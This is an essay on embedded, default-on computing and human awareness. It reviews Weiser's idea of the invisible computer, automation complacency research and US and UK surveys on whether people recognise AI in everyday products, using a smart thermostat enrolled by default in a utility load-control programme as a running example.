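# How embedded and default-on computing affects what people notice, check and choose

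## What it means for a computer to become invisible

Embedded computing is computing built into an object or service that people use for some other purpose, such as a thermostat, a car or an email program. Someone who buys a car to get to work gets the processors with it. Manufacturers ship many of the features that run on this hardware default-on, meaning they run unless the user finds the setting and turns them off. Human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines), psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied how such systems affect people, but they use "invisible" and "unaware" to mean several different things.

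### Weiser's proposal

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), coined the term ubiquitous computing in 1988 to describe many small computers, spread through the surroundings, that people use without conscious attention. He explained the idea to general readers in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 article in *Scientific American* that took writing as the model. Scribes once had to know how to make ink and bake clay. Now text appears even on street signs and sweet wrappers, and literate people read a street sign without noticing that they are reading. Companies had sold more than 50 million personal computers by 1991, but Weiser compared the state of computing to writing in the time of the scribes.

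The electric motor was Weiser's other precedent. Around 1900, a typical factory had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Cheap small motors let manufacturers give each tool its own motor, and later put many motors into one machine. Weiser counted 22 motors and 25 solenoids, electromagnetic devices that work parts such as door locks, in the shop manual of an ordinary car. He wrote that an attentive driver might be able to tell when a motor started, "but there would be no point to it".

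The examples rest on a psychological claim. Weiser argued that when people learn something well enough, they stop being aware of it, and only then can they use it without thinking and turn to something else. *The World is Not a Desktop* (Weiser, 1993) gives two simple examples. A person wearing eyeglasses looks at the world, not at the glasses, and a blind man tapping a cane feels the street. He added that tools are invisible only within a context of use, and that much of this invisibility comes from practice. He could still type text editor commands that he had long ago consciously forgotten.

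Mark Weiser later turned the idea of the invisible computer into a programme for designers with John Seely Brown, then the head of PARC. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, Weiser and Brown (1996) divided attention into a centre and a periphery, which contains whatever people are attuned to without explicitly attending to it. A driver thinks about the road or the passenger and ignores the engine, yet notices an odd engine noise at once. Weiser and Brown called technology calm when it moves easily between the two. People can then keep track of more things, and can take control of something by bringing it back to the centre.

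Weiser and Brown's favourite example was the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. Eight feet of plastic hung from a small motor in a corridor ceiling, and the motor was wired to a network cable so that passing data made the string twitch. A busy network set it whirling with a characteristic noise. It was a novelty at first and then faded into the background, where people in the nearby offices could still see and hear it. Weiser and Brown also required that the individual, not the environment, be in charge of what moves between the centre and periphery of attention. This is a demanding standard, which an engine that ran silently until it failed would not meet.

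### Three ways to be invisible

Weiser wrote in 1991 that most of the new computers would be "invisible in fact as well as in metaphor". A computer can be physically hidden, like a chip behind a cover or a sensor in a ceiling, or so familiar that people ignore it, like a thermostat they pass in the hall every day. Weiser's phrase covers both conditions but leaves out a third, in which nobody has announced the computer or what it does. These conditions can occur separately. A patient knows about a pacemaker even though it is hidden, while the owner of a television in plain view may not know that last night's software update switched on a new data-collection feature.

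How people come to notice each of these again matters for oversight. They tend to notice something familiar when it malfunctions, as with the engine. They need a label or an indicator light to notice something hidden. When a feature is unannounced, the owner has no reason to look and doesn't know there is a setting to look for.

Weiser's psychological argument covers only familiarity. The reader of the street sign spent years learning to read, whereas a default-on feature can go unnoticed from the first day without any learning. His own article gives an example in its sketch of a future working day, where a woman called Sal has lost the manual for her garage-door opener. She writes to the manufacturer and learns that she can enter a code to make the manual beep, because the company had fixed a tiny computer inside the cover. Sal is pleased, although she had been keeping a networked device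 in her garage without knowing it.

Weiser warned that hundreds of networked sensing computers in every room could serve a totalitarian state very well, and that one rogue device could record everything that happened there. He also remarked, while discussing software installation, that it might be impossible to find all the computers in a room. By the time Weiser, Gold and Brown published *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s* (1999), the laboratory had operated a working system and faced newspaper headlines about Big Brother in the office. They thought the problem, which they left open, was one of control more than privacy. When a system is both invisible and extensive, they wrote, it becomes hard to know "what is controlling what", where information is going, what has broken, and what any action will set off, "including simply walking into a room".

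### One thermostat, three kinds of awareness

Psychologists had distinguished several kinds of unawareness well before this. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people were unaware of a stimulus, unaware of their response to it, or unaware that the stimulus had affected the response. In one of these, Bem and McConnell asked people to write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely typically moved towards the position in the essay. They also misremembered their opinion from a week earlier as matching their new one, while a control group remembered accurately. Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, asked researchers to specify whether consumers fail to notice the feature that triggers an automatic mental process, the process itself, or its outcome.

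Unlike a laboratory stimulus, a device keeps doing things, so the division needs adjusting. Awareness of presence is knowing that an automated system is there. Awareness of operation is knowing what the system is currently sensing, deciding or sending. Awareness of influence is knowing that the system has changed one's own belief, choice or action.

Consider a thermostat in the hall of a house with hot summers. It has an occupancy sensor and reduces the cooling when nobody seems to be home. Its software also learns the owner's preferred target temperatures (setpoints) from her adjustments and applies them on a schedule, so she has less to do by hand. The electricity company has enrolled it by default in a load-control programme, which lets the company raise the setpoint remotely on afternoons when demand peaks.

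Similar products and programmes are already on the market. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) names Nest's Auto-Schedule and ecobee's eco+ as commercial forms of setpoint learning. *Do Smart Thermostats Make for Smart Demand Response Programs?*, from NRECA, the American association of rural electric cooperatives, describes thermostats that combine learning with occupancy sensing, and how these features have changed the design of demand-response programmes, which cut consumption at peak times. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, explains that utilities can control equipment in the home directly, with the homeowner's permission. The nearest real case of default enrolment comes from a vendor, Uplight, whose *Consumers Energy Provides Free Smart Thermostats w/ DR Enrollment* advertises "automated demand response pre-enrollment", though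 the customer still has to order the thermostat.

Suppose first that the owner knows about all three functions. At four in the afternoon the house is too warm, and she cannot tell whether the sensor has failed to detect her, the schedule is wrong or the utility has intervened. It has not occurred to her that the device might be changing her habits. She has only awareness of presence. Something like this seems common among people who chose to buy the device. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people who lived with a Nest, ten of whom also kept a diary for three weeks. They generally liked it but had difficulty understanding how it worked, and some invented workarounds.

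A neighbour with the same model sees on the display that the setpoint has gone up to 26 degrees and the cooling has stopped. He knows what the thermostat is doing but not that a load-control system is present, and he assumes his daughter changed the setting. E Source, a research firm that serves utilities, describes real customers who found their thermostats changing settings "on their own", and some who said they had been duped into enrolling by a sweepstakes entry or a free thermostat. In older programmes, someone had to come to the house to install a switch for the air conditioner, so enrolment was hard to overlook.

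A third owner has started going to the library on hot afternoons because her house gets stuffy. She correctly blames the thermostat, but thinks it is an ordinary one with a fault. She has awareness of influence, but does not know that an automated system is at work or what it is doing.

The last two cases depend on how one describes the system. Someone who had never noticed the box on the wall could hardly know what it did. The cases are possible because one box holds several automated functions, and a person can know about the box without knowing about the functions. Embedded products are usually like this, so ownership, which surveys can count, is weak evidence of awareness.

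Someone who has the other two kinds of awareness can still fail to notice influence. A thermostat owner may choose 22 degrees more or less at random in the first week, live with it for a year because the schedule repeats it, and come to think of it as the temperature she likes. If asked why, she will probably say it is comfortable. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions by drawing on their theories of what would plausibly cause a choice, and a schedule is not the first cause that comes to mind.

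The default effect is people's tendency to choose an option more often when it is what happens if they do nothing. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this effect in about 1,000 Canadian households over 17 months. All of them could earn small rewards for using less electricity during three-hour peak events, which happened three or four times a month. One group had to cut back by hand. Another could use an app to control heating thermostats, water heaters or car chargers remotely. The last group had the same equipment, but the utility made the cuts itself unless the household pressed a button to stop it. Consumption fell by 5.3% in the first group, 4.8% in the second and 26.3% in the third.

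On event days when a household did not open the app at all, the automated homes still cut their use by about 22%, against roughly 2% in the others. Automation can therefore do a good deal with little or no attention from the household. These households knew about the system, however, because they had agreed to take part and the utility notified them 21 hours and again two hours before each event. The experiment measures what happens when people don't need to act, but it doesn't show how people behave if they have never heard of the programme. Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled*, which drew on a white paper written with a company in the business, reports that 35% of consumers said they barely noticed a difference during an event. That figure doesn't show this either, because people can feel no difference and still know that an event is taking place.

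### Who is supposed to be watching

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than one should, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) observes that researchers had typically treated the two separately.

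*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. An omission error is a failure to act because the automated aid gave no alert. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, either without checking it against other information or despite what that information shows. A homeowner makes an omission error if she lets her pipes freeze because her thermostat gave no warning. She makes a commission error if, while away, she accepts the app's suggestion to turn off the heating in an "empty" house where she knows her mother is asleep.

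Complacency is defined by what people should check, but for many people near an embedded system it is not obvious what that is, or whether they should check anything. Scholtz, in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002), distinguished the roles that people take towards robots. A supervisor monitors the machine and makes sure that any intervention goes to the right person. A bystander does not explicitly interact with the robot but shares a space with it, and so needs some idea of how it will behave. Scholtz expected supervisors, but not bystanders, to have a specialised display.

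Three roles are enough to describe the people around household and office devices. A monitor has a duty to check the device, a user has no such duty, and a bystander never chose the device. For the thermostat, the monitor is an engineer at the utility, the owner is a user, and a lodger whose movements trigger the occupancy sensor is a bystander. In Weiser's story, Sal is a user because her window shows her electronic traces of her neighbours' comings and goings that morning, and the neighbours are bystanders. People are not always clear about which role they have. For example, a driver who must supervise a car that steers itself has a monitor's duty but may feel like a user.

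Most experiments study people assigned to monitor a system. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, points out that the research grew out of fields with trained staff and formal responsibilities, especially aviation and healthcare. One of Skitka's experiments is typical of this research. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulation, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenter trained everyone, gave them practice trials with feedback, and told those with the aid that it could miss events or be wrong, but that the other instruments were always accurate.

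Afterwards, all 40 students with the aid remembered that the gauges were accurate, and only three called the aid perfectly reliable. On average, the group thought it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. The students knew that the automation was there and that it could fail, had accurate gauges to check it against, and if anything underestimated it. The owner of the default-enrolled thermostat has had no practice trial and no warning about errors. A missed gauge counted as an error in the simulator because the experimenter had told the students to watch the gauges, but nobody has told the owner to watch the thermostat.

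## Theories of why reliable systems drop out of attention

A thermostat's owner has no duty to watch it, so she will look at it only if something draws her attention. Philosophers, sociologists, psychologists and engineers have tried to explain why people don't notice working equipment. They disagree about what makes people notice it again, and some argue that failing to look is not always a mistake.

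### The hammer and the word processor

Much of the discussion in computing about disappearing tools goes back to Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), and Weiser listed Heidegger's "ready-to-hand" among several names for the effect. Heidegger's example was a hammer. While the hammering goes well, the carpenter attends to the work, and the hammer is ready-to-hand. If the hammer is too heavy or its head comes loose, he stops and looks at it as an object with properties. Heidegger thought that a missing tool or an obstacle could interrupt the work in a similar way.

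Winograd and Flores brought the idea to software design in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). They described a writer at a word processor who thinks of words and sees them appear on the screen. When a letter fails to appear, the writer notices the keyboard and its stuck keys. If the fault lies deeper, the writer may discover that the program has separate parts for handling the keyboard and the screen. Winograd and Flores called such an interruption a breakdown and wanted designers to anticipate the ones users would meet.

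This version of Heidegger's idea tends to lose his point that skilled handling "is not blind; it has its own kind of sight", a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger*. A carpenter, for example, can feel through the handle that a hammer's head is loosening before it flies off. Alan Dix, a researcher in human-computer interaction, was explaining Heidegger's term "ready-to-hand" for a book when he realised that he knew it only from secondary sources, and he began to doubt that he had understood it.

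The hammer is a poor model for a device that acts on its own. Someone using a hammer holds it the whole time, and a fault interrupts the work. The owner of a thermostat isn't handling it, so she can't feel how it is working. If it also sends records of her movements to the manufacturer, she isn't interrupted whether the transmission succeeds or fails.

In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, distinguished technologies that people perceive through, such as eyeglasses, from instruments that they read and from machines that they deal with almost as they would with another person. He put heating, lighting and refrigeration in a separate category, background relations, in which someone sets the control and then lives in the conditions that the machine maintains. Ihde argued that these machines shape experience even though nobody is attending to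 them. For instance, a family with central heating can spread through the house on a winter evening, while a family with one stove sits around it.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher who built on Ihde's work, argued in *What Things Do* (2005) that technologies help shape what people perceive and do. He later used obstetric ultrasound as an example. A routine scan presents the fetus as a possible patient and gives the parents a decision they would not otherwise have faced. Verbeek also added a category, immersion, for surroundings that sense and respond to people.

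Ihde and Verbeek give a reason to expect technology to influence people even when no breakdown reveals the influence, as with the owner who comes to think of 22 degrees as the temperature she likes. They offer no way to measure its size. The ultrasound example also shows that a machine can have this kind of effect without being hidden, because the parents know they are having a scan.

### Infrastructure that people see when it breaks

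*Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) defines infrastructure by eight properties. Among them are that it sits inside other structures, that people do not have to reassemble it for each task, and that it becomes visible when it breaks down, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

Star and Ruhleder drew their evidence from the Worm Community System, an unsuccessful piece of software that let biologists share data about a nematode. They interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on, and others had turned to new internet tools. Star and Ruhleder concluded that a system becomes infrastructure only in relation to what particular people do. For example, a cook treats the water supply as part of making dinner, a plumber treats it as pipes to work on, and a city planner treats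 it as a variable in an equation.

Whether a system is invisible therefore depends on the person. The utility's engineer, for example, may look at the load-control programme all day. Star and Ruhleder also argued that people learn to take equipment for granted as they join a community, while outsiders still have to learn about it. If that is right, a house guest may spot a sensor that the family stopped noticing years ago.

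The anthropologist Brian Larkin thought scholars had too readily repeated the idea that people notice infrastructure only when it breaks down. Drawing on other anthropologists' fieldwork, Larkin (2013) called the idea "a partial truth" and, as a description of infrastructure in general, "flatly untenable". An activist in a Mumbai slum could recount the history of its water supply in technical detail, and residents knew its two pipes by the names of the politicians who had supplied them. Rural Zanzibaris knew how much electricity each of their appliances used. Soweto residents could take apart, reassemble and hack their water meters.

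Larkin's argument was mainly about politics and display, but his cases also suggest that people keep track of a working system when it costs them money or when someone could take it away. Few owners of a default-on feature have either reason to keep track of it, since it usually comes with the product at no separate charge.

Even when people notice a breakdown, they may not learn much from it. Young (2021), in *Now You See It (Now You Don't)*, argued that infrastructure works because people constantly maintain and repair it, and that others learn little about this work when the infrastructure fails. Residents learn from a power cut that they depend on the grid, but not what line crews had been doing to maintain it. The man who blamed his daughter for the thermostat's new setting noticed the change but knew nothing about load control.

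### Habituation

Psychologists have a simpler explanation for part of this: habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus when the cause is not tired muscles or sense organs. Thompson and Spencer's *Habituation* (1966) set out its usual features. Weak and frequent stimuli produce habituation faster, the response recovers if the stimulus stops for a while, and a strong new stimulus can restore the response. Someone who has stopped hearing the refrigerator may hear it again after two weeks away, or notice the silence when the compressor cuts out.

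If habituation is the cause, people should be bad at noticing a constant signal, such as a small green light that is always on, and better at noticing a change. A new warning should work for a while and then lose its effect. But habituation requires a stimulus that the person once responded to. Like Weiser's argument from familiarity, it therefore doesn't explain why people overlook a feature that was unannounced from the start.

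### Bainbridge's ironies

In process plants and cockpits, even people whose job is to watch the automation may not notice when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including checking that the automation works. Citing earlier research on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but she asked who would notice when the alarm system failed, since the operator would not be watching closely if the automation had worked acceptably for a long time. Managers could make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

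Bainbridge also saw that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees a trend until it is out of control. For example, an air conditioner that is slowly losing refrigerant runs longer to hold the same temperature, so the room stays comfortable and nobody notices the fault until the hottest day of the year. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and she was prepared to have "alarms on alarms" for rare but urgent events.

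Bainbridge's most serious irony concerned competence. Companies install a computer because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer takes in more factors and works faster than the operator can, he can't check its reasoning as it runs and can only decide whether the results look acceptable. His own skills meanwhile fade from lack of use, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. An electricity company can have its engineers practise on a simulator, but nobody trains householders, and the better their thermostat works, the less practice they get.

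Operators do not always come to trust the machine. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought pure monitoring was one of the worst types of job because it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

Researchers still disagree about why it is so hard to keep watching a system. The traditional view was that vigilance tasks are tedious but undemanding. Grier (2003) argued that they take effort, and that performance declines because the effort wears people down, not because they become mindless. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed that attentional capacity shrinks when automation lowers the workload, which would leave an operator with less to draw on in an emergency. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention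 is theoretically impossible for people. Rest breaks make sense if effort is the problem, whereas an operator whose capacity has shrunk may need more to do.

Ordinary learning may be enough to produce some of the same behaviour. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a neural-network simulation that does not assume that operators are lazy. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect and what happens when the automation occasionally hands the task back to the operator.

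### When not checking is correct

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that an operator can miss a failure without having done anything wrong. Someone with several instruments to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. Their *Attention and Complacency* (2000) argues that researchers cannot show complacency until they have worked out how often the operator should have looked. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, quotes their warning that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. Moray later distinguished complacent monitors from sceptical ones, who look too often, and "eutectic" ones, who look about as often as they should.

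The core of the argument fits on one line. A check pays when

p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that the system has made an error, h is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error by a home energy system costs the owner $200, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check takes 50 cents' worth of time and trouble. Checking when there is an error then saves $160 on average (h × L), so checking is worthwhile only if the system errs more often than about once in 320 uses. If it errs once in 1,000, an owner who never checks is behaving sensibly. She will still lose $200 eventually, and someone who examines only that error may call her complacent.

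Suppose a system errs once in 100 uses. A check saves the user $1.60 on average and costs 50 cents, so she should make it. But she has to estimate the error rate from the errors she notices. If she notices only one in five, she will think the system errs once in 500 uses. A check then seems to save only 32 cents, so she stops checking. Over 1,000 uses, she saves $500 on checks but loses the $1,600 they would have saved her.

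Her mistake can also perpetuate itself. With these numbers, she must notice about 31% of the errors before checking looks worthwhile. Someone who checks every time will notice at least 80% of them, estimate about one error in 125 uses, and keep checking. Someone who has never checked notices only the errors that become obvious without checking, and if those are one in five, she never starts. Both reason correctly from their own experience with the same product. When a feature is on by default, people start out in the second person's position.

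Checking also teaches people how reliable the system is, a benefit the inequality leaves out. A new owner who is unsure of the error rate therefore has a reason to check more than the inequality alone would justify, at least for a while.

The other terms matter just as much. Bainbridge's operator, who can't follow the computer's reasoning, has a low h. If a check catches only 10% of errors, it is worthwhile only when the system errs more than once in 40 uses, so it is rational to stop checking a system that errs once in 100. The better remedy would be to make the errors easier to see. If the loss is $200,000 and the other original numbers stay the same, a check is worthwhile when the system errs more than once in 320,000 uses. Nobody could learn such a rate from personal experience, so years of good service are very little help in deciding whether to check.

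The calculation also changes when the loss falls on someone else. Suppose the owner bears only $20 of the $200 loss and her lodger bears the rest. Checking is then worthwhile for her only if the system errs more than once in 32 uses. If it errs once in 100, checking is still worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted, but not for her, so telling her the true error rate would not change her decision. She would check if she were liable for the whole loss, or if each check cost her less than 16 cents. The lodger has more reason to check but may not have access to the app.

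Benchmarks for how often people should check an automated system are hard to build. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Bagheri and Jamieson built one for a flight simulation in which people steered with a joystick, managed fuel tanks and watched four gauges whose faults the automation usually corrected. They used preliminary tests to estimate how performance on each task depended on how often people looked at it. The best strategy was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

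Bagheri and Jamieson compared the eye movements of 24 people with the optimal rate of looking at the gauges. Those whose automation had constant, high reliability looked too seldom at first, but by the eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks they were moving towards the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which should develop with longer use.

Their optimum was almost the same whether the automation corrected 14 of every 16 faults or only nine, partly because they scored the task by the percentage of failures missed. Missing both failures in a reliable block therefore counted as much as missing all seven in an unreliable one. If instead every failure does the same damage, as in the inequality above, watching the less reliable automation is worth three and a half times as much, so even a carefully measured benchmark depends on how someone chose to define a loss.

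### Should designers show the seams?

Several computing researchers have objected to invisibility as a design goal. Matthew Chalmers, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, wanted designers to let people see and use a system's seams, the places where its limits show, such as the edge of wireless coverage or the uncertainty in a location reading. In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), Chalmers and Ian MacColl traced the idea to Weiser, who had spoken in favour of "beautiful seams". Chalmers and his colleagues later built a mobile game whose players learned where wireless coverage ended, because they had to leave it to collect virtual coins and return to bank them. On a thermostat, a seam might be a display of who last changed the setpoint, or of the sensor's estimate of how likely it is that the house is empty.

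Yvonne Rogers made a different objection in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006). Calm systems have to work out what people want without asking them, and researchers had found this extremely difficult. Rogers also doubted that calm computing was a good aim. She preferred technology that prompts people to do things for themselves, such as the handheld probes that children used in one project to measure light and moisture in a wood. Her argument has more force for systems that make choices on people's behalf than for appliances such as refrigerators, which don't need to be engaging.

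In *Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2007), Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist then at Intel, and Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, questioned the idea that ubiquitous computing would be seamless. They argued that it had already arrived, in places such as Singapore and South Korea, as a patchwork of devices, networks and rules that someone had to hold together. By always describing ubiquitous computing as about to arrive, researchers could assume that such problems would be gone by the time it did.

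A good reply to all three objections is that attention is scarce. Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist, wrote in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. Weiser expected hundreds of computers in a room, and a person who gave 300 of them ten seconds each day would spend 50 minutes a day on one room. Most of them would be worth no attention, like the motors in Weiser's car. Extra signals can also make things worse. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators.

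The reply is convincing where failures do little harm or are obvious, as with most motors and light switches. It is much weaker where a failure is hard to notice and does serious harm, or where the feature serves someone other than the person living with it. A system can also show what it is doing without interrupting anyone. The owner can easily ignore the line on the thermostat's display, and can read it when they wonder why the house is hot.

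### The missing quantities

Theory cannot settle how often people misjudge a system, or by how much. In the worked example, an owner who notices 40% of the errors will keep checking and one who notices 20% will stop, but real users of thermostats or email filters could resemble either one. People can also underestimate a system, as Skitka's students did with their aid, and may then check it too much.

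The inequality also assumes that the person has some estimate of the error rate, even a bad one. Someone who has never heard of the load-control programme has no estimate to correct and has never decided whether to check it. To find out how common this is, researchers have to ask people what they know about the systems around them.

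## Surveys: do people know the systems are there?

Pollsters have mostly studied this question by asking people about AI. Maese, in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, reported for the polling company Gallup in January 2025 that nearly all Americans use products with AI features and that 64% don't realise it. Gallup had surveyed nearly 4,000 US adults online in late 2024 with Telescope, which it describes as an organisation working towards the responsible advancement of technology. Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, a story for the news site Semafor, called Telescope an AI investor.

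When Gallup asked people whether they had used an AI product in the past seven days, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. It also asked about six common products: voice assistants, navigation apps, weather apps or sites, social media, streaming services and online shopping. In the past week, 99% had used at least one of these and 83% had used at least four. Of those who said no to the AI question, half had used five or six of the products and another 37% had used three or four.

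### What the 64% counts

The headline figure includes both people who said they don't use AI and people who weren't sure. Those who weren't sure haven't denied using it, and "not sure" is a sensible answer for someone who can't tell what runs inside a weather app. Without the unsure respondents, the figure is at most 50%.

It also depends on what counts as AI. Gallup defined it as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which arguably includes a pocket calculator. Weather apps were the most widely used item on the list, at 87%, followed by streaming at 83%. A person can know that a streaming service picks films for her and not call that AI. Jones compared the respondents to people who don't know all the ingredients in their takeaway dinner, and the comparison is a good one because those people still know that someone cooked it.

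Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are the hardest item on the list to dispute as AI. Half of adults had used one that week, including 35% of those who said they had not used AI and 47% of those who were unsure. That works out to about 24% of all adults who had used a voice assistant without saying they had used AI. Counting only voice assistants therefore lowers the 64% figure to 24%, or to about 18% if the unsure are excluded. Still, nearly half of the people who had used a voice assistant did not say they had used AI.

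The 64% could also be too low. Gallup's list left out chatbots, so a person might have answered yes because of ChatGPT without knowing that a navigation app used AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* overlooks this when it restates the result to say that only 36% realised that "these products use AI". Those respondents had said only that they used some AI product. Brookings is more careful about its own survey, warning that respondents may differ over what counts as using AI and may not know when they are using it.

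### Chatbots come to mind first

In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* and asked how often they thought they interacted with AI. Of these adults, 36% said at least several times a day, including 7% who said almost constantly. Another 30% said between once a day and several times a week, and 34% said less often.

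Some of the 34% must be wrong if social media feeds and spam filters count, but they may not have been thinking of those. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports answers to an open question about what first comes to mind when people think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, compared with 8% for robots and science fiction and 7% for images and videos. Search engines got 3%, and virtual assistants and social media got 2% each. Household devices had no category of their own.

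Chatbots are among the least embedded forms of AI, since people open them on purpose and usually know what they are. Someone who tells Pew that she interacts with AI less than several times a week may be accurately reporting how often she opens ChatGPT.

AI summaries at the top of search results are a more embedded case, because they appear whether or not the person wanted one. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults whether they ever read these summaries, 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% were unsure. Men were slightly more likely than women to say yes (63% against 57%), and people aged 65 and over were much less likely to than younger adults. The "no" answers are hard to interpret, because some of these people recognise the summary and scroll past it, while others may read it without noticing the label. Browsing records are a better way to study what people do once a summary is on the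 screen.

### Owners who say their thermostat has no AI

Gottfried and colleagues asked people whether they had a thermostat, doorbell or vacuum cleaner of any kind at home, then asked the owners whether theirs used AI.

| Device | Adults who have one | Owners who said it uses AI | Owners who said it does not | Owners who were not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 90% | 13% | 83% | 4% |
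| Doorbell | 68% | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 92% | 14% | 84% | 2% |

Of all adults, 11% said they had a thermostat with AI, 18% a doorbell with AI and 13% a vacuum cleaner with AI. Thirty-five percent said they had a smart speaker, but that question did not mention AI, so it measures only ownership.

Most of the 83% probably have an ordinary thermostat and answered correctly. The survey can't distinguish them from people who have a learning thermostat and don't know it, because nobody checked the model. Asking respondents to read out the model number would largely fix this.

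The small share of owners who answered "not sure" is not very reassuring either, because people give that answer when they have some reason to doubt. An owner whose utility enrolled her by default has no such reason, so she would confidently answer "no", and the survey would count her with the owners of conventional thermostats.

Pew explained in its question that some thermostats learn heating and cooling patterns, and named Google's Nest as an example. This helped people recognise that function, but the question didn't mention others. An owner could correctly answer yes without knowing about the occupancy sensor or the load-control programme. If the thermostat doesn't learn, its owner could correctly answer no even though the electricity company can change its setting.

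### Recognising AI on a list

An earlier Pew study, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023), tested people's knowledge instead of asking for their impressions. In December 2022, 11,004 US adults answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and a "not sure" option. The share who correctly identified the use of AI was 68% for fitness trackers, 65% for customer-service chatbots, 64% for product recommendations, 62% for cameras that recognise faces, 57% for music playlists and 51% for spam filters. Only 30% got all six right, and 31% got two or fewer.

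People scored lowest on the spam filter question, which may cover the most thoroughly embedded item. Spam filters run by default, and a good one gives people little reason to think about it. But the differences between items are modest, and some could come from the wrong answers offered. For the fitness tracker question, these were thermometers, home COVID tests and pulse oximeters. In the public version, Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, the wrong answers about customer service include a page of frequently asked questions and a feedback survey, so a person who knew very little could answer by elimination.

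The quiz also tests what people know about products in general. Someone may know that email services use AI to catch spam but never consider that her own service has just put a message from her landlord in the spam folder.

Kennedy and colleagues compared the scores with people's estimates of how often they interacted with AI. Among those who got all six questions right, 44% said they interacted with it at least several times a day, against 12% of those who got two or fewer. The high scorers probably did use more of these products, since frequent internet users also scored better. But part of the gap must come from high scorers recognising AI more often, because people can only report the encounters they recognise. This affects every survey that asks people how much AI they use.

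British surveys show that people's answers depend heavily on whether the question identifies the product as AI. In the UK government's *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings*, the question presented all the tools as types of AI, so respondents did not have to recognise them as AI. Among people who had heard of AI, 75% expected to use predictive text at least once a month over the next year, 62% virtual assistants and 60% online recommendation algorithms. Only 38% expected to use chatbots that often, although chatbots are the AI tools Americans think of first.

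### Famous systems and obscure ones

People's awareness of a system can have very little to do with whether it is in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Of these, 93% had heard of driverless cars, which were not yet part of everyday life in Britain, and 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses how likely a person is to repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, although both were already in use.

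The Ada Lovelace Institute attributes the difference to media coverage, which seems right, since driverless cars make good news stories. Loan applicants see a decision but not what produced it, so they have less chance of finding out than thermostat owners, who can see the device. The "heard of" measure also overstates awareness, because it includes people who once read an article about computers assessing benefit claims but don't know whether a computer assessed their own.

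Awareness of AI as a subject, by contrast, is now almost universal. DSIT (2026), the UK's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% were at least aware of AI and 54% had used "AI-powered digital assistants" in the past three months. Researchers can therefore no longer learn much about who knows what their devices do by asking whether people have heard of AI.

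### Who knows less, and whether that is changing

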